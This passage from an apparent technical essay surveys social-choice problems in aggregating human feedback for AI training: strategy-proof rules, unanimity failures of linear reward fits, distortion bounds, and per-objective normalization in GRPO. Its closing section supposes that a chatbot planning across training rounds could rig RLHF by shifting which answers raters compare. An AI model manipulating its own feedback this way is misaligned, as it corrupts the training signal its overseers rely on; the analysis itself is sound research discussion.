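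Range normalization would not solve the general problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorems to prove that with k raters, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the total value that the best policy would achieve. The values in their proof already run from about 0 to 1, so normalizing the range does not remove this limit. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) sets aside the problem of estimating preferences and studies which rules for combining reported preferences are strategy-proof, with random dictatorship as its main example.

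Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that a policy can set every feature independently of the others. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median across raters, and follows the policy that does best on the medians, allowing for estimation error. With perfect estimates, only the sign of each median matters, so a rater gains nothing by exaggerating and a common scale is unnecessary. With noisy estimates, a small incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater.

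The assumption excludes the example with two raters, in which choosing more of one feature means accepting less of the other. The guarantee about total value also requires the median to approach the average as the number of raters grows. This condition fails when preferences are lopsided. If 60 percent of raters value a feature at 1 and the rest at −10, the median is 1 and the average is −3.4, no matter how many raters there are.

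### Overruling everyone

A flexible reward model at least respects unanimity, because an answer that everybody prefers to another has a higher Borda score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a simpler model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, may not. They prove that, under mild conditions, any method that fits the weights by minimizing a convex measure of error can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Such a method can also contradict the majority on some pair even when a weighted sum could match the majority on every pair. The standard Bradley–Terry fit is one of these methods.

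A simplified version of their construction shows how unanimity fails. Three answers have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Most raters give both features a weight of 1, and the rest give them weights of −2 and 1. Everyone likes the second feature, but the two groups rank the three answers in opposite orders. The best fit to their comparisons gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight of zero. If one new answer has one unit more of the second feature than another and a tenth of a unit less of the first, every rater prefers it, but its fitted reward is lower. The method will still make this mistake if the data include comparisons of the new answers, as long as they are a small enough part of it.

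Ge and colleagues design a rule that meets both conditions, based on how many others each answer beats by majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a learning algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than the standard fit, on both synthetic and real preference data.

### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far the standard method can fall short of the highest possible average value. They assume that every user's values lie between 0 and 1, and that each user chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, where a number β sets how reliably users pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time.

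If each user makes only one comparison, every method has cases in which the best policy is better by a factor of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. For the Borda rule, Gölz and colleagues prove that the factor is never more than the square of this number, or about 6.4. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers the limit to twice the number, or about 5.1.

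Nash learning from human feedback, a method unrelated to Nash voting, has the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half the time against those of any rival policy. Its advantage over RLHF grows when the trained model has to stay close to the original one, as it normally does. The guarantee for Nash learning then stays the same, but the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β. A reward model can fit the common comparisons at the expense of rare ones, and the rare ones may involve the only answers the trained model can realistically choose between.

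These figures depend on a common scale that the raters never supplied. In the case that proves the limit of 2.5, a small minority values one answer at 1, and everyone else has only slight preferences. Range normalization would give the slight preferences as much weight as the strong one, so a method that ignored the minority would have lost nothing by that measure.

### Normalizing each rater and each objective

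Some developers ask for numerical ratings, but one rater may give mostly sevens and another mostly fours. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a separate scale and zero point for each rater and pulls the estimates towards those of the whole group, a standard way to avoid relying too heavily on a few ratings. This corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale, but it can't show whether one rater cares more than another.

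Normalizing each objective separately has become common in training since the start of 2026. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With several objectives, designers usually added the rewards before normalizing, which lets the reward with the largest variance dominate. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each objective's rewards within the group before adding them. Designers can still weight the normalized rewards, as in *Decomposer* (2026), which uses the method to train a model that turns music into computer programs.

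GDPO is the narrow variance normalization described earlier, with the average set to zero, applied separately to each prompt. It therefore has the same bias that favoured the picky owner. If one answer in sixteen meets an objective, that answer's normalized score is √15, or about 3.87. If fifteen meet it, each scores only 0.26. Answers with equal scores in the designer's original units may have unequal scores after normalization. For example, if one answer in sixteen meets the first objective and half meet the second, an answer that meets only the first scores 2.87 in total, while one that meets only the second scores 0.74.

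*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that separate normalization can give different training signals to answers with the same weighted total. The paper treats this as an advantage because the signal keeps information that the total loses. It is less desirable if the designer chose the weights to express how much each objective matters.

The scale also changes as the model improves. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) points out that a reward for correct formatting may reach its maximum early in training and drown out the reward for accuracy, so it normalizes the two separately. But under this rule, the gap between meeting an objective and missing it is 2 when eight of sixteen answers meet it and 4.13 when fifteen do. An objective therefore gains weight when the model has almost mastered it,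 then drops out of the calculation once every answer meets it.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) adds the rewards in their original units and changes only the divisor of the total. In one of its examples, a single large-scale reward accounts for 91 percent of the variance that sets this divisor under ordinary GRPO. The new divisor uses the correlations between rewards, which don't depend on their units. This controls the size of the training signal without changing the designer's exchange rate between objectives.

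### Learners that influence their own feedback

None of this work seems to test a learner that can affect which reward it learns. Ecoffet and Lehman fix the credences, Kleine Buening and colleagues give each rater a fixed set of examples, and the designers of multi-objective training choose the objectives and weights themselves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) comes closest to raising the issue when it compares alignment with content moderation, where a deployed system changes the inputs and feedback it later receives.

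The Borda result suggests how this could happen in RLHF. If developers draw the two answers in each comparison at random, but some answers come up more often than others, the reward model ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, in which a win against a common answer counts for more than a win against a rare one. In the example with three groups of raters, B ranks above A only if C makes up more than a quarter of the answers.

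Suppose the three answers are equally common at first, so the reward model prefers B. The developers train the chatbot on this reward and then collect new comparisons of its answers. The chatbot now rarely gives answer C, so the next reward model prefers A, although no rater has changed their mind. The learning process is therefore riggable. A chatbot that maximizes reward one answer at a time has no reason to exploit this, but one that planned across rounds of training might.

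Numerical ratings would avoid the problem, because an answer's average rating doesn't depend on which other answers come up. Normalizing each rater's ratings by their variance would reintroduce it, because that variance depends on the mix of answers the rater sees, which the chatbot produces.
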